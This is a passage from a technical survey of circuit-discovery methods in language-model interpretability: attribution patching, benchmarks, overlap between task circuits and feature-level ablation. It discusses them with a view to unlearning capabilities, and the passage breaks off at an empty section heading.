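EAP assumes that the loss changes linearly between the clean and corrupted activations, which is often untrue. In a small model completing Python documentation, EAP scores explained only 27% of the variance in the effects measured by actual patching. EAP still recovered circuits found by hand better than ACDC did, on average across three tasks. Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP to discard most edges with little compute, then running ACDC on the rest.

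The linear assumption fails worst when the gradient is zero at the clean activation. Suppose an edge's activation $z$ is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the loss is $\max(0,\, 1-z)$. Corrupting the edge raises the loss from 0 to 1. But the loss is flat around $z = 2$, so EAP multiplies the change of $-2$ by a gradient of zero and estimates that the edge has no effect.

Hanna and colleagues' solution is to average the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), scores an edge as

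$$(z'_u - z_u)\; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\!\left(z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)}{\partial z_v}$$

where $z$ and $z'$, without the subscript, are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. The model therefore runs on blends of the two prompts. With $m = 5$, and assuming that the activation in the example moves in step with the blend, the five points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is $-1$ at the first two and zero at the rest, for an average of $-0.4$, and the score is 0.8. This is much closer to the true effect of 1. The price is about five times as many gradient computations.

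EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on all six tasks that Hanna and colleagues tried with GPT-2 small. On the capital–country task, its circuits recovered at least 20 percentage points more of the model's performance than EAP's at every size. On a grammar task, choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet", EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges were empty once the team removed the parts with no route from input to output. But on the indirect-object task, both gradient methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance when the team scored edges by logit difference, while circuits based on actual patching passed 80%.

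Relevance patching uses the same product of two factors, but replaces the gradient with a signal passed backwards through the network under rules that conserve the total attribution from layer to layer. It needs only one backward pass. The circuit found depends partly on the method used. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran relevance patching and EAP-IG on five models and found that their component scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23% of the components that appeared in either, less than the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks.

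### Learning which edges to keep

A third family of methods treats circuit discovery as a training problem. The model's weights stay fixed, and the optimiser adjusts a mask with one number $a_e$ between 0 and 1 for each edge. In simple form, the objective is

$$\min_{a}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_G \,\|\, p_a) + \lambda \sum_e a_e$$

where $p_a$ is the output of the masked model. A mask value of 0.7 might mean that the edge carries a blend of 70% clean activation and 30% corrupted. The second term pushes the values towards zero, so an edge survives only if losing it would noticeably change the output. After training, the researcher rounds the mask to a yes or no for each edge. Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, is one widely used version.

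The optimiser changes all the edges together, so it can account for combinations that are missed when each edge is scored separately. But training a mask takes many steps and a lot of memory, and Chen and colleagues found that the resulting circuit depends on the mask's starting values.

### Testing a circuit

The basic test is faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. If $m$ is a measure of performance such as logit difference, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated, a common score is

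$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it recovers none of that performance. Wang and colleagues used a simpler version that directly compares the circuit's logit difference with the model's. The circuit's was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so they credit it with 87% of the model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still leave out much of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues dropped two groups of heads that affect the model's behavior from their circuit: the backup heads and the heads that work against the answer. The remaining circuit came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, which made it more faithful than the circuit that included those heads.

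Completeness is meant to catch such omissions. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, removing $K$ should have about the same effect on the circuit as on the full model $M$, so that

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

stays small, where $F$ is the average logit difference. Remove the name movers, for example, and the smaller circuit fails while the full model carries on with its backups. Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit passed when they chose subsets at random or removed whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the subsets that would embarrass it most, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. There was evidently still a good deal missing.

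Nobody can check every subset, and the results vary a lot with the sample. Chen and colleagues use a simpler measure, which is how much the full model's performance on the task drops when the circuit is deleted. This is also closer to what matters for unlearning, which is whether the model can still do the task without the circuit.

The third criterion, minimality, requires every component to contribute to the circuit's performance. For each head $v$, there should be some set $K$ of other components such that removing $v$ from the circuit after removing $K$ noticeably changes performance. Every head in Wang and colleagues' circuit met this criterion, though for some the change was only about 1% of the model's logit difference.

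All these scores depend on what replaces the missing activations. Setting them to zero can break later components that rely on their usual average value, so Wang and colleagues used averages. They computed these averages over sentences with three different names, because averages over the task's own sentences would still have carried the information that a name is repeated. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny models built to run known algorithms. It recovered the circuits perfectly when the replacements were zeros but poorly when they were corrupted activations.

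The corrupted prompt also matters, as it does for single components. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), citing Miller and colleagues (2024), say in *MIB* that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. If it replaces a name with a random one, for example, the circuit only has to account for choosing the right name over that random one. A faithfulness score of 87% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which ablation and corrupted prompts were used.

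### Which methods do best?

*MIB*, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, was an attempt to compare methods under the same conditions. It covers four tasks (indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions) and four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. For each method, Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at a range of circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges up to the whole model, and compute two scores:

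$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit containing a fraction $k$ of the edges. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that do the task well. CMD, the circuit–model distance, rewards circuits that behave like the full model, including its tendencies to get things wrong, and zero is best. The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit. For that model, the score is the probability that a method ranks an edge in the circuit above one outside it.

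The table gives results for the three settings in which the team could run every kind of method, and for the known circuit.

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small (CMD) | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 (CMD) | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 (CMD) | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
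| EAP-IG, blending prompts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

Hanna and colleagues' version of EAP-IG, which blends prompts, did best on average across both scores and all settings. A variant that blends internal activations came close but takes longer to run, by a factor that grows with the number of layers.

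Exact edge patching did surprisingly poorly, given that the gradient methods are designed to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They ran it on fewer examples because it is so slow, and it tests each edge with all the others intact, which may not predict the effect of removing thousands at once. The second reason can't fully explain the result, because the learned mask method evaluates many edges together and didn't score highest either.

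The ablation used in the search mattered at least as much as the algorithm. On indirect objects in GPT-2 small, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when it searched with corrupted prompts and 0.29 when it searched with averages. But the benchmark tests every circuit with corrupted prompts, so it favours methods that search with them.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that a follow-up competition later that year brought improvements but no clear winner. One team calculated EAP-IG scores on repeated resamples of the data and discarded edges whose scores kept switching sign. Their circuits had some of the best CMD scores, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1 they scored 0.45, far worse than EAP-IG's 0.14. Another team averaged the scores from three gradient methods and from Edge Pruning, which they started from EAP-IG's scores. On indirect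 objects in GPT-2 small, this raised CPR from 1.85 to 2.43. A CPR above 1 means that the circuits beat the full model on average, presumably because they leave out components that work against the answer. Such circuits may help find what supports an ability, but they describe the model's behavior poorly. Most entries covered only some of the models, so the comparison is incomplete.

### AND, OR and ADDER relations

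Many of these methods start with a working model and corrupt parts of it. This can miss backup components, as Heimersheim and Nanda had pointed out, and better approximations would not fix the problem. Chen and colleagues developed the point into a more systematic account of what each direction of patching can find.

They call a relation AND when a component $B$ needs both of two earlier components, $A_1$ and $A_2$, and OR when either is enough. In their third kind, ADDER, $B$ sums the separate contributions of its inputs. Suppose each input is 1 when clean and 0 when corrupted, and let $x = A_1 + A_2$. Then $\max(0,\, x-1)$ behaves as an AND, $1 - \max(0,\, 1-x)$ as an OR and $x$ itself as an ADDER. The table shows how the output of $B$ changes when a researcher patches only one input.

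| Relation | Corrupting one input, starting with both clean | Restoring one input, starting with both corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| OR | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| ADDER | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

Only the ADDER inputs show up in both directions, so a method that patches in one direction will miss components.

How much it misses depends on the algorithm. When the search works by corrupting edges, EAP scores each edge while all the others are clean, so neither input of an OR appears to matter, and it drops both. ACDC tests $A_1$ first, finds no effect and deletes it. $A_2$ then has no backup, so ACDC keeps it. Which input survives depends only on the order of the search. A learned mask also tends to keep one, because dropping both would hurt faithfulness and the mask is penalized for each extra edge.

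Chen and colleagues looked for these relations in GPT-2 small by searching in both directions. They labelled edges AND if only the corrupting search found them, OR if only the restoring search did, and ADDER if both did. They then removed edges one or two at a time. A pair of AND edges had an effect of 0.50 on the output, measured by KL divergence, and removing either edge reduced this to 0.04 or less. A pair of OR edges had an effect of 0.28, which fell only to 0.27 when either edge was removed. The ADDER pair had an effect of 0.65, which fell by about half when one edge was removed.

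The labels are approximate. If one search keeps many more edges than the other, some ADDER edges end up in the wrong group, so the team made the two circuits the same size. Comparing the two circuits also can't identify other possible relations, such as an exclusive OR. Still, the groups made sense on the indirect object task. OR edges nearly always came from heads with the same function, as expected of backups, while AND edges typically came from heads with different functions.

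The smallest faithful circuit needs every edge from each AND and ADDER gate but only one from each OR gate. To disable the behaviour, it is enough to delete one edge from each AND gate, along with every edge from each OR and ADDER gate. A circuit chosen to be small and faithful can therefore omit the backup routes that would let the model keep a capability after an unlearning edit.

The proposed remedy is to search in both directions and minimise the sum of the two errors, which at most doubles the computation. Deleting circuits found this way hurt the model more than deleting circuits with the same number of edges found by corrupting alone, and the two kinds were about equally faithful. The circuits from the two-way search also varied less from run to run. On the indirect-object task, two Edge Pruning circuits of 5,000 edges differed by about 510 fewer edges on average when the search used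 both directions. Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a toy unlearning task.

### Circuits for factual knowledge

The indirect object task only requires the model to copy a name from the prompt, whereas recalling a fact requires information from its weights. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for circuits that recall facts, mainly in GPT-2 medium. They tested edges one at a time, as ACDC does, removing each by setting activations to zero. They kept an edge if removing it lowered the log-probability of the right answer by more than a threshold.

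Each circuit in their main test covered a type of knowledge, such as the languages of countries, rather than a single fact. The team built each circuit from examples that the model answered correctly and tested it on others. They counted an answer as correct if it was among the ten most likely tokens. The circuits contained between 92 and 573 edges, less than 10% of the graph. They got an average of 73% right on the examples used to build them. Random circuits of the same size scored zero on the test examples.

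Individual circuits varied widely around the average. The circuit for country languages kept all of the model's accuracy on the examples used to build it, while the circuit for the colour of a fruit's inside kept only 20%. On the test examples, the circuits scored slightly higher than the full model, 47% to 44%. For country languages the gap was much larger, 75% to 16%.

Yao and colleagues suggest that other components were adding noise that the circuit leaves out. But a top-ten measure is lenient, because a circuit that raised the scores of common languages in general could do well on it without having much information about any particular country. Deleting one fact would require a circuit for that fact, and these tests don't show whether the method can find one.

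The team also traced individual facts. For "The official language of France is French", two attention heads in the fifteenth layer feed an important MLP block three layers later. One attends to the word "language" and outputs related words. The other attends to "France", and its output already contains "French". After the MLP block, "French" becomes the top prediction at the last token, and other heads then strengthen it.

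This broadly agrees with Geva, Bastings and colleagues' finding that attention extracts the answer from the subject's position. In GPT-2, however, Yao and colleagues saw the answer's rank rise gradually through the early and middle layers instead of the answer appearing in a late step. In TinyLlama, a small model with a different design, the rank rose much more abruptly. The circuits contain both attention heads and MLP blocks, which is further evidence against looking for facts in MLP blocks alone.

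These circuits probably leave out some backup routes, because the search only removed edges from a working model. If two routes can each produce the answer alone, this kind of search keeps at most one. Chughtai and colleagues found several mechanisms that add up in favour of an answer. These resemble an ADDER, so a search in either direction should detect the larger ones.

Results are worse on harder questions. In the original *MIB* comparison, the best CMD for Llama-3.1 was 0.01 on indirect objects but 0.18 on the more difficult set of school science questions. Random scores gave 0.74 on both. The science questions test reading and reasoning as well as recall, so the worse result can't be attributed to stored knowledge alone.

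## Do different tasks use different circuits?

A circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour on one task and still consist mostly of parts that the model needs for every task. Deleting such a circuit would remove many other abilities along with the target. Li and Subramani found that circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks were much the same from task to task. Circuits made up of individual neurons differed far more between tasks, but they also differed between examples of the same task.

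### Measuring consistency and specificity

The study covers six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and the easy and challenging sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions. The five models come from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and have 2.6 to 4 billion weights each.

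For each task, Li and Subramani scored every component on 1,000 examples, using EAP-IG and, separately, relevance patching. The circuit for example $i$, $C_i$, is the 10% of components that score highest on it. The task's circuit, $S$, contains every component that appears in at least half of the example circuits. They also tried other thresholds, but the results below use 10% and half unless noted. They repeated the analysis with two kinds of components: attention heads and whole MLP blocks (234 to 1,188 per model), and single MLP neurons (229,376 to 350,208 per model).

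A circuit is consistent if the same parts recur across examples. Reuse measures how much of a typical example's circuit belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

To test whether the circuit matters, the researchers set its outputs to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other examples. Removing any large group of components harms a model, so they compared the result with a capacity-matched control, a random set of components from outside the circuit with the same number of each type. Necessity is the extra harm done by removing the circuit:

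$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the control set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

A circuit is specific if ablating it harms its own task more than it harms others. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the percentage points of accuracy that task $A$ loses when researchers ablate the circuit of task $B$. With six tasks, the specificity gap for $A$ is

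$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5} \sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

If addition loses 80 points when its own circuit is removed and an average of 50 when one of the others is removed instead, the gap is 30. This compares the effects of several circuits on one task, whereas someone removing a capability wants to know the effects of one circuit on several tasks. But the two comparisons give the same number when averaged over all six tasks, because both use the same 30 cross-task results.

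The Jaccard overlap of two circuits is the number of components they share divided by the number in at least one of them. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no components.

### Heads and blocks against neurons

| Circuit | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, relevance patching | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
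| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

Ablating the heads and blocks that EAP-IG found for another task did almost exactly as much damage as ablating those it found for the task itself. The neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks, even though the neurons that recur across examples cover only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. The pattern held when Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

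The overlaps fit these results. Under EAP-IG, the component circuits of two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. In the Gemma models, the overlap was never below 0.62, and Boolean logic and indirect object identification had identical circuits. Neuron circuits overlapped by at most 0.19, except for those of the two ARC sets, which overlapped by 0.35 to 0.56.

The EAP-IG component circuits are probably less necessary than the results suggest. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, so a control set drawn from outside the circuit has none and cannot match it. This also makes the tiny specificity gap less surprising, because a model that has lost most of its MLP blocks will probably fail at everything, whichever task's circuit the researchers removed. With circuits of only 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific in most of the models.

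The neuron circuits are also less cleanly separated than a gap of 29 points might suggest. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating a task's own neuron circuit removed all of the model's accuracy on addition and between 55% and 72% of its accuracy on the colour and science tasks. But ablating another task's neuron circuit still removed between 26% and 31% of the model's accuracy on these tasks, which would be a lot of collateral damage for an unlearning method.

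### Removing the shared and exclusive parts separately

One possible remedy is to remove only the components that belong to one task. Li and Subramani tested this with stricter circuits, which included only the heads and blocks that appeared in all 1,000 example circuits. They split each pair of circuits into a shared part and two exclusive parts, then ablated each part separately.

Removing the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the parts exclusive to one task usually harmed other tasks at least as much as that task, and for three tasks these parts were hardly necessary. Li and Subramani suggest that these parts are either noise from the attribution method or components that contribute to the task but can't support it alone.

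Addition was the exception: it lost 95% of its accuracy when its exclusive components were removed, compared with an average of 25% for the other tasks. Those components may include whole MLP blocks, at least in Llama-3.2-3B, where an addition example's circuit contains all 28 blocks and the other tasks' circuits contain between 17 and 22 on average. Some capabilities may therefore be separable even at this coarse level, but one case out of six is weak evidence.

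At the original threshold, all six EAP-IG circuits of Llama-3.2-3B shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head sent 76% of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text, a pattern known as an attention sink. Another sent 74% to the body of the prompt, often to the tokens that mattered most, such as the digits in addition and the names in indirect object identification. The third attended unusually strongly to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. The three heads seem to have general-purpose roles, but the analysis covered only 16 prompts per task and did not examine the 14 MLP blocks.

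### Features are specific but not much more consistent

Neurons may be the wrong unit of analysis. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and hope each one corresponds to a single concept. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments on Gemma-2-2B with features from existing autoencoders.

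The feature circuits behaved much like the neuron circuits. Their average specificity gap was 28.3% of the intact model's accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for heads and blocks. Average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons. Most of that increase came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. The main advantage of feature circuits was their smaller size, an average of 226 units compared with 2,242 for neuron circuits. A dictionary four times as large did not improve reuse on the three tasks tested.

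Indirect object identification shows why low consistency matters for removal. When Li and Subramani ablated the 256 features shared by at least half of the examples, the model's accuracy stayed at 100%. When they instead ablated each example's most important features, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from example to example. An unlearning method that targeted only what the forget set's examples have in common could likewise miss the features that produce the answers.

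### Does a shared circuit mean a shared algorithm?

Earlier work took the reuse of components as a sign that a model solves different tasks in the same way. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 medium, indirect object identification, where the answer is a name, and giving the colour of one object from a list. Both tasks require the model to pick one of several items in the prompt and copy it. The two circuits shared 25 of the 32 most important attention heads (78%). They differed mainly in how the model chose what to copy. In the name task, some heads steered the copying heads away from the wrong name, while in the colour task, other heads directed them to the right object.

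The heads that suppress wrong names were active on the colour task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues forced three of these heads, and a fourth head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to, to attend to the wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. The copying heads also attended less to the wrong colours, as expected if they work the same way as in the circuit for names. Some improvement was expected because the researchers had to specify which colours were wrong, but the change in the copying heads is good evidence that the two tasks use the same mechanism.

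*Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) studied ten operations on strings, such as copying, reversing and swapping the first and last symbols, in a small model trained to perform them. Each circuit was a set of individual output activations from attention and MLP modules. Most pairs of circuits overlapped by 0.20 to 0.30, and those for reversing, swapping and shifting by 0.36 to 0.42. Some of this overlap would be expected by chance, since the largest circuit contained 39% of the activations, and two random circuits of that size would overlap by about 0.24. Neither the circuit for repeating a string nor the one for reversing it could repeat just the last symbol, but merging the two produced a circuit that did so with 78% accuracy.

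Li and Subramani object that such studies do not distinguish a shared algorithm from parts that every task needs. This objection is weaker against Merullo and colleagues, who also examined unrelated tasks. The name circuit contained only 3 of the 18 components that GPT-2 medium used to complete a range of years, and 4 of the 16 that it used to recall capital cities. However, they patched only attention heads when searching for the name and colour circuits, so the 78% overlap excludes MLP blocks, which dominate the overlap in Llama-3.2-3B.

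The two tasks also seem to share fewer individual heads in larger models. Of the ten heads with the strongest direct effect on each task, five were shared in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Even in GPT-2 XL, though, several of the heads important for names did the same kind of copying on the colour task, so two circuits can do similar work with different components.

### Counting connections gives a different answer

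Two tasks can use the same MLP blocks but connect them differently. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared edge circuits for ten tasks, from verb agreement to recalling capitals, in five models with two to eight billion weights. Every MLP block appeared in every circuit, but the median overlap in edges between two tasks was only 0.11. Recalling a country's capital and recalling a capital's country, which are nearly the same task, had an overlap of 0.43.

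Hanna and colleagues also found low overlap between most tasks when they counted heads and blocks instead of edges, which conflicts with Li and Subramani's result. They studied mostly larger models and chose the smallest circuit that recovered 85% of performance, instead of combining circuits from individual examples. It isn't clear whether either difference explains the conflict.

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) presents evidence that arithmetic is fairly separate from language. In five models, the circuits for calculating a sum were relatively similar whether it was written in digits or in words. But they were not similar to the circuits for merely spelling out the same expression. Arithmetic circuits also overlapped little with circuits for grammar and word meaning, and mostly failed when the researchers ran them on those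 tasks.

Even so, Kisako and colleagues warn that low overlap doesn't prove independence, because both tasks may depend heavily on a few shared edges. In *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026), for example, circuits for tasks about cyclic sequences such as weekdays and months could support repairs from one task to another despite low overlap. High overlap doesn't guarantee similarity either. For 13 kinds of relation between sentences, *Discursive Circuits* (2025) found no correlation between how many edges two circuits shared and how well one could do the other's task, although the overlaps varied too little for a strong test. Anyone planning to remove a capability should therefore ablate the candidate circuit and measure the damage to other tasks, rather than estimate it from overlap.

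The wording of a task can change its circuit as well. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports average overlaps of 0.30 to 0.66 between the edge circuits for variants of the same task. In one case, a variant's own circuit recovered 93% of the model's performance on that variant, while another variant's circuit recovered 39%. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) casts doubt on whether researchers can find a comprehensive circuit for a task, since they can't try every phrasing. Unlearning with a forget set that has only one style of question could leave other circuits for the same knowledge intact.

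The answer format can also confuse comparisons between circuits. For ARC and the colour questions, Li and Subramani's corrupted prompts contain the same options in a different order. Patching therefore finds components that help choose the right letter, but it can miss those that supply scientific knowledge, because they may do the same thing on the original and corrupted prompts. Under relevance patching, the circuits for the colour and science questions overlapped by 0.46 to 0.86, even though the colour questions need no science. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem with two tasks that both require a yes or no. Researchers often test for hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and deleting a circuit found this way could make a model worse at choosing letters without removing the knowledge.

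### Why circuits overlap, and what this means for removal

Li and Subramani suggest that MLP blocks do work that every task needs, such as turning tokens into useful representations. The 14 shared blocks in Llama-3.2-3B support this, as does the presence of every MLP block in Hanna and colleagues' circuits. But MLP blocks can't account for all of the overlap. When Li and Subramani used circuits containing 30% of the components in Qwen3-4B, the addition circuit shared an average of 221 components with the circuit for each of the other tasks, compared with about 100 for random sets of the same sizes. The model has only 36 MLP blocks, so many of the shared components must be heads.

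If the blocks are infrastructure, deleting a whole block is a poor way to remove one capability. Protecting every shared block wouldn't work well either, because models seem to recall many facts in those blocks. A shared block may therefore be a conflict component, but an editor might be able to change it safely, since fine-tuning can make much smaller changes than zeroing a block's whole output.

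Some of the overlap between tasks may only reflect how large the blocks are. Each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 MLP blocks has 9,216 neurons, so two tasks could use entirely different neurons and still share every block. In that case, someone editing the model could separate the tasks by changing individual neurons instead of whole blocks.

Superposition would make separation harder. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses the term for representing more features than there are dimensions, where a feature is a property of the input represented as a direction in the network's activations. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as dimensions (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026), so some features have to overlap.

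The smallest example has two features and one neuron. Let $f_1$ be 1 when a text is about virology and $f_2$ be 1 when it is about cookery, and let both otherwise be 0. The network stores $x = f_1 - f_2$ and recovers the features as

$$\hat f_1 = \max(0,\, x), \qquad \hat f_2 = \max(0,\, -x)$$

If a text is about virology alone, $x$ is 1 and the network recovers virology. If it is about cookery alone, $x$ is −1 and the network recovers cookery. If it is about both, $x$ is 0 and the network recovers neither, so the scheme works only if the two topics rarely occur together. Ablating the neuron would erase both topics, but preventing $x$ from rising above zero would erase only virology.

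Removing one feature can slightly weaken others when a model represents more features than it has dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the example of three colours represented in two dimensions. If their directions are 120 degrees apart, deleting one direction shortens the other two vectors by about 13%.

It is unclear how much of the overlap in real models comes from superposition. If superposition were the main cause and the autoencoders recovered the true features, feature circuits should have been much more consistent than neuron circuits. They weren't, but the autoencoders left 6% to 53% of the variance in the activations unexplained, depending on the layer, and ablating a feature doesn't remove that unexplained part.

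**Artefacts of the attribution method.** The circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, so the choice of method affected the component circuits more than the choice of task did. In the Gemma models, EAP-IG circuits consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks, while relevance patching circuits included many more attention heads. At least some of the apparent sharing between tasks probably comes from EAP-IG tending to select the same components regardless of the task.

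*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) finds that importance scores vary between inputs even with exact patching, at least on two tasks in GPT-2 small. A developer who wants to remove a capability should therefore treat a circuit found by one method as a list of candidate components, and check it with a second method and with ablations on new examples.

Models may reuse components across tasks because many tasks need the same operation. Li and Subramani suggest that this reuse could help explain how models learn from examples in a prompt, by applying familiar retrieval operations to new material. The repair of the colour task is the best evidence here that a mechanism can carry over from one task to another.

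If this explanation is right, overlap comes partly from what makes a model useful, and better circuit discovery won't remove it. An editor would have to target what is specific to a capability and leave the shared operation alone. In GPT-2 medium, four of the seven copying heads that help recall capital cities also help copy names and colours. Disabling those heads to make the model forget a capital would damage its ability to copy from a prompt, so a better target would be the information about the country that the heads read.

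## Do smaller units separate what larger components mix?

Two tasks can share every MLP block in a model and still use different directions within those blocks. Take a single weight matrix that serves two abilities, and suppose it has the form

$$W = u_1 v_1^{\top} + u_2 v_2^{\top}$$

The first term turns inputs along $v_1$ into outputs along $u_1$, and the second term does the same for the other ability. Setting the whole matrix to zero removes both abilities. Subtracting the first term removes only the first ability, even though it may change every entry of the matrix.

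An editor who knows only $v_1$ could block that direction by replacing $W$ with $W(I - v_1 v_1^{\top})$. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are unit vectors and $c$ is the cosine of the angle between them, an input along $v_2$ then produces $1 - c^2$ of its former output along $u_2$. The second ability loses 1% of its signal when $c = 0.1$ and about half when $c = 0.7$.

*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) states two hypotheses behind this approach. The first is that a small part of the network contributes disproportionately to a hazardous capability. The second is that, within that part, the capability occupies a few dimensions that overlap little with those of retained abilities. Li and Subramani's results are somewhat encouraging, since their circuits of neurons and features were far more specific to their tasks than circuits of heads and blocks. But nobody knows the right directions in advance, and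 there are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as a sum of such terms. Any method of choosing them has to be judged by the same measure, how much the model forgets for a given loss of other abilities.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Sparse autoencoders learn their features from a model's activations on ordinary text, without labels. In symbols, an autoencoder represents an activation vector $x$ as

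$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

where each $v_i$ is the direction of one feature, $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is, $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon(x)$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on feature activity, so most of the $f_i(x)$ are zero for any given input. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used 64 times as many features as the activations had dimensions, and their autoencoders still left 1% to 15% of the variance unexplained.

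A transcoder uses the same kind of dictionary to imitate a computation instead of a state, predicting an MLP block's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the outputs of several later ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) links these features into attribution graphs, which estimate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.

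Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, write that this approach has found circuits for a variety of behaviours in production models. They also point out that it doesn't fully explain where attention heads attend, and that the general connections between features are so noisy that researchers need a separate graph for each prompt. A graph can therefore suggest where one answer came from, but anyone who wanted to delete the underlying fact would have to check many other prompts that use it.

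### Removing an unwanted cue

Marks and colleagues build their circuits from autoencoder features. They treat each feature and each error term as a node, estimate its effect with gradients, as in attribution patching, and keep the nodes and connections with large effects. On verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million weights, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Ablating a few feature nodes eliminated the ability, whereas doing so with neurons required ablating hundreds.

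The comparison slightly favors the features, because an error term counts as one node but holds a vector of unexplained activity. The circuits did much worse without the error terms for the residual stream.

The team then tried to use a circuit to remove a classifier's reliance on gender. They trained the classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses, but the training biographies included only male professors and female nurses, so it mostly learned gender. The circuit behind its answers had 67 features. The researchers inspected them all and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, such as features that promoted words associated with women. They set those 55 to zero and tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women in each job.

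| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features ablated, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons ablated | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignored gender would get 50% accuracy on gender. Retraining on the same biased biographies didn't bring the gender cue back, presumably because the features that carried it stayed off. Marks and colleagues couldn't choose neurons by hand because almost none had a recognisable meaning, so they used the balanced labels to pick the 55 neurons. This gave the neuron method an unfair advantage, but its result was still much worse.

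This result is striking, given that people chose the features by inspecting them. But a gender cue in a two-way classifier is a much easier target than a body of knowledge, and the model is tiny.

### Switching features off at run time

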